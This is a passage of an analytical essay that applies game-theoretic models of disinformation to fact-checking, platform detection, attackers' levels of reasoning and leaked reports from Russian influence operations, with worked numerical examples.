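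If lying carries no penalty and the types differ only in their limits, then in equilibrium every type lies as much as it can, because more bias always moves the public further, and the public subtracts the average bias. With the figures above, an attacker who could manage a bias of only 0.4 would leave the public at 41 per cent, and one who sent the same message without bias would leave it at 32 per cent. An attacker therefore has to lie about as much as people expect just to offset the public's correction. This makes published statistics on disinformation less useful than the simulations suggest. They describe what attackers did when the public was not correcting for bias, and if lying does carry a penalty, attackers may well lie more or less once the public starts to correct for it.

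A ministry that faces an unsuspecting public needs only its own distribution on μ. It can calculate its chance of winning for each value and take the average. In the example with ρ = −0.1 and p = 0.51, full strength is already slightly better than silence at a bias of 0.05 (0.502 against 0.500), so the ministry should speak unless it is nearly sure the bias is tiny.

The game would change more if each side had its own estimate of p, perhaps from its own polls, because which side wants an ignorant public depends on who is ahead. If the noises are unrelated, both sides keep silent when both believe they are ahead, and both send noise at full strength when both believe they are behind. Each side would then need to estimate whether the other thinks it is winning, since its own best choice could depend on that.

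### Audiences that check

The public in these models doesn't check the information it receives, though real people can, with time and effort. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) studies an audience that can learn the truth with some effort. The sender can't lie, but he chooses how informative his public evidence will be, and more informative evidence takes more effort to produce. Each audience member sees the evidence, decides whether to check, and then accepts or rejects the sender's proposal. Each member's type is how much effort checking takes, which only that member knows.

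Checking by the audience can help or hurt the sender. Suppose people accept a proposal if they think it is more likely good than bad, and checking reveals which it is. A wrong decision is a loss of 1, and the effort of checking is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 on the same scale. If the evidence leaves people 60 per cent sure the proposal is good, they would accept it without checking. Checking is worth 0.4 to them, their chance of avoiding a mistake, so 40 per cent of them check, and 16 per cent of the whole audience find a flaw and reject the proposal. If the evidence leaves them 30 per cent sure, they would reject it without checking. But 30 per cent of them check, and 9 per cent of the whole audience discover that the proposal is good and accept it, so their effort helps the sender.

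Cheaper checking can therefore make the sender disclose less. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that the audience can end up worse off. Their formulas give an example in which the proposal starts with a 15 per cent chance of being good and evidence is fairly expensive for the sender (a cost parameter of 4 in their notation). When the highest cost of checking is 1, the sender pays for evidence that has a 14 per cent chance of raising the audience's belief that the proposal is good to even odds. When the highest cost falls to 0.67, the sender discloses nothing. The share of people who check rises from 15 to 22.5 per cent, but so does the share who make the wrong decision, from 10.7 to 11.6 per cent. A government that subsidised fact-checking tools and judged the subsidy by how often people used them would mistake this for a success.

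The effect depends on the sender having something true to disclose, so it applies more to a political party or a company than to a network of fake accounts. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) models a sender who may want to mislead. A bad sender sends the messages that a good sender would send if the facts were different. People who are unsure of both the facts and the sender still disagree, even after infinitely many messages. Similarly discouragingly, giving people the option to fact-check doesn't limit this disagreement, though it can help if the sender cares about his reputation.

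Whether people's checking adds up depends on how they affect one another. When Lukyanov and Safaryan let people share what they find, each has less reason to check, because someone else may do it. Wider sharing can still leave people better off, partly because they spend less on checking. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) assumes the opposite, that checking is more productive when one's neighbours check too. If W is a table of how much attention each person pays to each other person, and ψ measures how strongly neighbours' efforts reinforce one's own, equilibrium efforts are proportional to

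(I − ψW)⁻¹ × 1,

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Two people who listen only to each other, with ψ = 0.5, each check twice as much as they would alone. The most central people in the network check the most. In this model a government should persuade the best-connected users to check, since their effort spreads. In the sharing model, the same campaign could lead everyone else to stop.

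### Producers who find truth expensive

Warin (2025), in *Mis-, Dis-, and Malinformation*, gives the private information to the people who make the content. Two producers each choose between truthful messages and misinformation. Telling the truth has a low or high cost, and each producer knows only his own cost. Each believes that the other's cost is low with probability q. The audience makes no choices and is represented only by the probability p (unrelated to the p above) that a message reaches and persuades people.

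Suppose a truthful message is worth 10 if the other producer is truthful too and 6 if he isn't, while misinformation is worth 5 in either case. If p is 0.8 and only low-cost producers tell the truth, the truth gains a producer

0.8 × [q × (10 − 5) + (1 − q) × (6 − 5)].

With q = 0.6 this is 2.72, so a producer tells the truth if doing so costs him less than that. The limit falls to 1.76 if q falls to 0.3, and to 1.12 if a platform's algorithm instead makes misinformation 40 per cent more valuable. As with the two platforms deciding whether to remove fake accounts, doubt about the other side matters because each producer's honesty makes the other's more rewarding.

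Warin's condition for a stable misinformation equilibrium is less convincing. If every producer misinforms whatever his cost, the other producer's type can't affect anyone's choice, so q should not appear in the condition. It does cancel out of the lemma on which the condition rests, but it reappears in the theorem because the theorem includes the payoff from a fully truthful outcome, which can't occur in that equilibrium. The payoffs also don't distinguish a deliberate liar from a careless reporter, so the model explains why false content is common better than it explains a planned campaign.

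### Platforms that detect

A platform can also check messages on everyone's behalf. *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection* (Yang, Yao and Zhou, 2025, *Management Science*) studies a sender who knows whether his type is high or low and claims to a receiver to be one or the other. An imperfect detector then signals whether he lied. In the model, as the detector gets more accurate, low-type senders lie more at first and only later lie less.

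A small game with made-up numbers reproduces the pattern. Of 100 accounts, 30 belong to doctors and 70 to impostors. All the doctors say they are doctors. An impostor who makes the same claim loses 0.3 and gains 1 if people believe him. People believe a claim only if it is at least as likely to be true as false. The detector wrongly flags 10 per cent of the real doctors.

| Share of false claims the detector flags | Share of impostors who lie |
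|---|---|
| no detector | 43% |
| 30% | 55% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 96% |
| 80% | 5% |

Without a detector, impostors lie just often enough that half of all claims are false, because if they lied more, nobody would believe any claim. A mediocre detector flags some false claims, so an unflagged claim becomes more credible and more impostors can lie before people stop believing. Yang and colleagues call this the persuasive effect. People gain nothing from a detector that catches half the lies, because an unflagged claim is still as likely to be false as true.

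Once the detector catches more than 70 per cent of impostors, an impostor's chance of getting through is below 0.3, so lying isn't worthwhile even if people believe every unflagged claim. Despite this dissuasive effect, a few impostors still lie, because if none did, people would assume that every flagged account was a real doctor and ignore the flags. In the last row, about three of the flagged accounts are doctors and three are impostors, so people believe a flagged claim only occasionally.

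Yang and colleagues also ask how a platform should set its detector. For any share of lies it catches, the platform should make as few false accusations as the technology allows, but it shouldn't try to catch every lie it can, because a more sensitive detector also flags more honest messages. They find that a platform with a better classifier may do best to flag a smaller share of the disinformation. The share of false posts a platform removes is therefore a poor measure of detection quality, and regulators who set targets for it could push platforms away from the best setting.

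## Do real attackers, defenders and audiences behave as the models assume?

A defender who uses level-k reasoning to predict her opponent's behaviour has to estimate how many steps of reasoning he takes. In the launch-and-defend game, each extra step could reverse her choice. Laboratory experiments offer some guidance on the number of steps.

### How many steps people take

In the *beauty contest*, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player expects the others to pick at random, averaging about 50, and so picks 33.3. A level-2 player expects the others to pick 33.3 and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8. A player who continues this reasoning indefinitely picks 0, the only equilibrium.

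The economist Rosemarie Nagel published results in 1995 from a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Her charts, which Collins reproduces in *Level-k thinking*, have spikes at 33.3 and 22.2. Few players are at level 0, and most are at levels 1 to 3. The equilibrium guess of 0 does poorly against such players. If a third of them guess 33.3, a third 22.2 and a third 14.8, the winning number is 15.6, and a player who guesses 0 loses to everyone at level 3.

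Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players' Models of Other Players*, ran experiments with symmetric games in which each player has three actions. They looked for a type of player with rational expectations and for five types of imperfect reasoner, who differ in what they believe about the other players and in how well they choose given those beliefs. A player can therefore do badly by misjudging an opponent or by miscalculating, and a forecast of a foreign state's behaviour has to allow for both.

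The laboratory results help with the launch-and-defend game. With the ranges used for the table of levels, attackers at each level behave as follows:

| Attacker's level | Chance of defence he expects | Probability that he launches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.196 |

Rationality alone allowed any launch probability from 0.125 to 0.875. If attackers stop at levels 1 to 3 of reasoning, the range shrinks to 0.196 to 0.625. A defender whose estimate is 0.5 should defend if the launch probability is above 0.4, so the narrower range still doesn't settle her decision. If half of attackers are at level 1, 30 per cent at level 2 and 20 per cent at level 3, her forecast is 0.48 and she defends. If 20 per cent are at level 1, 30 per cent at level 2 and half at level 3, her forecast is 0.35 and she doesn't.

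Collins cautions that the data can match the theory without people actually thinking that way. Applying the theory to disinformation also assumes that someone who reasons at level 2 in a number game like the beauty contest would do so when planning a propaganda campaign. Economists who estimated the levels of firms found that larger firms reason at higher levels than smaller ones, so a state with a staff of analysts may reason at a higher level than a volunteer in a laboratory.

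Attackers' levels of reasoning are also harder to observe. In the beauty contest, each further step of reasoning lowers the number a player picks, so one choice gives a lot of information about that player's level. Attackers at every level in the table can launch a campaign, so a defender would need a long record of campaigns to tell the levels apart.

### What operators tell their paymasters

Thousands of leaked internal files let outsiders know more about the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm with close ties to the Kremlin, than about most attackers. Its best-known campaign, Doppelgänger, began in 2022 and imitated established news sites to weaken support for Ukraine. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) studied more than 3,000 of the files in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*. They conclude that the campaign had less impact than some Western analyses had claimed, and that countermeasures did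 not have the intended effect because the agency exploited them to strengthen its own position.

Espreso, a Ukrainian news outlet, quotes a leaked document in which the agency's team takes credit for the gains of right-wing parties in the 2024 European elections. The team's evidence is other people's opinion, since the document says that people everywhere credit those gains to Moscow's diplomacy and even more to its propaganda. A Western politician who blames Moscow for an election result may therefore be giving the agency evidence for its next report.

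A newer leak includes an internal report by the agency on a fake news video from June 2025, which claimed that Ukraine's president had bought his mother a $3.2 million flat in the Burj Khalifa in Dubai. According to RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*, the agency wrote the report a few days after the video appeared. It estimated that the story could have reached 86 million views worldwide and credited 19 contractors with more than 10 million of them. RFE/RL could not verify the 86 million. Two posts that it names have about 2 million and 1.5 million views, but these are not enough to establish the total.

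Russian operators in Latin America also seem to have exaggerated their impact. OpenAI banned them from ChatGPT and described the case in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). They used the chatbot mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value".

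Some of the operators' claims held up. They said they had posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. They also said that some schools had sent back photographs (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*). OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

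In Bolivia, the attacker's own reports matched the outcome less closely. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, obtained files in which a Russian organisation known as the "Company" describes the work it had "accomplished" there. Its mission was to strengthen the electoral position of President Luis Arce, who dropped out of the 2025 race before the vote.

All these documents are reports to a paying client, so they are weak evidence of what anyone believed. The models' single attacker is at least two parties here, a contractor who has some idea of how the campaign went and a client who decides whether to fund another. A client who understands the contractor's incentives should discount the reports, just as a public that expects a bias corrects for it. So every report could be inflated and the client's estimate could still be about right.

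CREST, the British Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats, thinks the overconfidence is probably real. In a 2026 study of foreign operations against the United Kingdom, it argues that Russian operators look at world politics, conclude that their work is having an effect, and keep investing in it. CREST is inferring what the operators believe, but its account fits the European election document well.

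### What overconfidence does to the game

In the launch-and-defend game, with a spread of 0.2 on both sides and attackers' estimates centred on 0.45, attackers launch with probability 0.474 and defenders defend with probability 0.696. If attackers overrate themselves, so that their estimates centre on 0.55, and both sides know this, defenders defend with probability 0.86. The probability of a launch therefore rises only to 0.561.

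The result is much worse if the defender doesn't know. If she still plans for the old range and the attackers expect her usual level of defence, the attackers launch with probability 0.725, and every defender who does nothing is making a mistake. A government would make this error if it based its guess of the attacker's estimate on its own sober assessment of past campaigns.

The agency's use of countermeasures to promote itself is a more serious problem for the models, which assume that defence can only hurt the attacker. Suppose that every defence exposes him and that he gains b from exposure, perhaps through a larger budget. If his estimate is 0.45 and he is certain to meet a defence, he expects 0.225 + b − 0.3 from launching. If b is more than 0.075, a quarter of the campaign's cost, he launches whatever the defender does. If b is 0.05, she can still deter him, but she has to defend 86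 per cent of the time instead of 67 per cent.

Governments can still announce that they have caught a campaign. If they also publish how few people it reached, the announcement should be less useful to a contractor.

### How far the campaigns travelled

OpenAI rates the operations it disrupts on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts into public discussion. In one of the October cases, an Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the US and Iran. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) gives the details of both. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an earlier case involving a fake think tank, supposedly based in Israel, where 34 of 36 sampled articles were copied. In another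 earlier case, OpenAI investigated posts of Chinese origin that made false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data.

| Operation | Visible reach | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts about a data leak | one platform, little or no engagement | 1 |
| Iranian comments on social media | few likes, views or replies | 2 |
| Russian fake think tank | low views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | 3, lower end |
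| Iranian articles under invented names | nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Russian operation in Latin America | press stories, fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The same Iranian operators appear in the table twice because they posted comments, which went almost unnoticed, and also placed articles, one of them in an outlet with nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's finding that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that place material in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. A model in which the attacker only decides whether to launch leaves out his most important choice, which is what channels to use. The election game includes that choice, so it is closer to what these operators do.

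The scale measures spread, and an article can spread widely without changing anyone's mind. Followers of an outlet may never see the article either.

### What governments can tell

The best British evidence on the defender's own estimate comes from CREST, which concludes that there is no adequate method for estimating the effects of foreign information operations on the UK, and that the government is highly vulnerable to both overestimating and underestimating them. At least six departments and agencies share the response and understand the threat differently, so the models also simplify by assuming a single defender with a single estimate.

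CREST breaks the problem into effort (the resources an adversary puts in), exposure (how many people in the target audience see the result) and effect (what it does to them). Analysts can misjudge each one. Operators often amplify grievances that are already circulating, so it is hard to say how much of a dispute they are responsible for. Automated accounts may inflate the counts of views and shares, and platforms have an interest in making content look popular. Some effects build up slowly through repeated targeting, so analysts who look for a quick reaction to one campaign will miss them.

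The political scientist Jacob Shapiro is more sceptical. In a talk summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), he finds that people often overstate the impact of online influence campaigns and that there is little evidence of major effects. This is compatible with the British study, since methods that can't detect a slow effect won't produce evidence of one. But it puts the burden of proof on those who believe in large hidden effects, as does the Lund finding about Doppelgänger.

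None of this gives a figure for the width of the uncertainty, so this calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose the defender thinks the chance of success is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and attackers launch with probability 0.474. By defending, she gains 0.066 if the chance is 0.7 and loses 0.029 if it is 0.3, an average gain of 0.018. She should therefore defend, as she would if she were certain that the chance was 0.5, because only the average of her own estimate matters for a single decision.

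The uncertainty matters when the defender decides whether to pay for better measurement. If she learned the true figure before deciding whether to defend, she would defend only when it was 0.7, which would raise her average gain to 0.033. She should be willing to pay up to 0.014, about a seventh of the cost of the defence, for a method that told her the figure. The benefit recurs with each new campaign, which is a reasonable argument for the measurement framework CREST wants.

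### Do audiences update like Bayesians?

View and share counts are also a poor guide to belief. In a separate piece on social media data, CREST describes researchers who read what accounts wrote when they shared a fake video about the British politician Keir Starmer. They classed 25 accounts as believers and 17 as sceptics, so counting all 42 as believers would have overstated belief by about two thirds. One sceptic wrote that Starmer "needs to go but this is clearly fake", so at least some people shared the video for reasons unrelated to whether it was true.

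The sample is tiny and includes only people who posted, but it suggests that Brody's contest may assume the wrong goal for some campaigns. In that contest, the attacker wins if the public ends up on his side of a yes-or-no factual question. CREST notes that some operations try to change feelings or behaviour rather than beliefs.

A survey that asks only for people's beliefs before and after exposure can't show whether they follow Bayes' rule, because it doesn't measure how reliable they think the source is. Suppose a reader gives a rumour a probability of 0.2, then raises it to 0.33 after seeing an article that repeats it. Her odds have doubled, so she has treated the article as twice as likely to appear if the rumour is true than if it is false. Another reader who stays at 0.2 has treated the article as no evidence either way. Both responses are consistent with Bayes' rule, given each reader's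 opinion of the source.

Repetition is a better test. An exact copy of an article the reader remembers contains no new evidence, so her belief should stay at 0.33. If she treats it as a second, independent report, her belief rises to 0.50. The British study cites a 2018 experiment by Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, *Prior exposure increases perceived accuracy of fake news*, whose title states its result. This is hard to reconcile with a public that weighs each message only for the information in it. Readers may forget where they saw a headline and take its familiarity as confirmation. In that case repetition can help an attacker, and also a health ministry with a true message. The models of the public's beliefs leave this out.

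The value of debunking depends heavily on timing. The Burj Khalifa video went online on 4 June 2025, and by the agency's count the contractors' copies had more than 10 million views within about five days. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation rebutted it only after it had spread. As an illustration, if half of the remaining views arrived each day, a rebuttal after two days that stopped all further spread would prevent only a quarter of the views. If it also reduced the chance of success by a quarter, instead of the half assumed in the launch-and-defend game, the defender would need to be twice as worried for the rebuttal to be worthwhile.

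### Which numbers the evidence can supply

OpenAI's cases allow a rough bound on the chance that a campaign takes hold. Of the 30 operations it has exposed, one reached category 5. Counting only category 5 as taking hold, and if the 30 were a random sample of all campaigns, the chance would be about 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 17 per cent. The sample isn't random, because it contains only operators who used ChatGPT and were caught. The bans may also have cut some campaigns short, and a looser definition of success would give a higher figure.

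Even so, 3 per cent is far below the 40 per cent in the epidemic game. At 3 per cent, an attacker who expects no defence breaks even only if success is worth 30 times the cost of the campaign. Even if an attack is certain, a defence that halves its chance of success is worthwhile only if a successful attack would do damage worth at least 60 times the cost of the defence. Real attackers still launch campaigns, so they either value success that highly, overrate their chances, or count something much more modest as success, such as a report that pleases the client. The leaked files make the last two explanations plausible but don't show how much each contributes.

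Budgets could put a lower bound on a client's estimate of a campaign's chance of success, since a client who pays presumably thinks that chance is greater than the campaign's cost divided by the value he puts on success. The files that Pamment and Tsurtsumia studied cover the agency's funding as well as its aims, but we would still have to guess how much the Kremlin values success.

The models start from both sides' estimates of the probability of the same event. Evidence from the Burj Khalifa hoax comes close to providing these. The agency's internal report gives its own figures for the hoax and mentions the Ukrainian rebuttal, so the attacker was keeping track of the defender's response. But its figures count views after the event, while the models require probabilities estimated beforehand. The rebuttal shows that Ukraine thought the story worth answering, but not how likely it thought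 the hoax was to succeed. To measure the two estimates, researchers would need dated forecasts that both governments made before the campaign began. To measure second-order estimates, they would also need each side's forecast of what the other expected.
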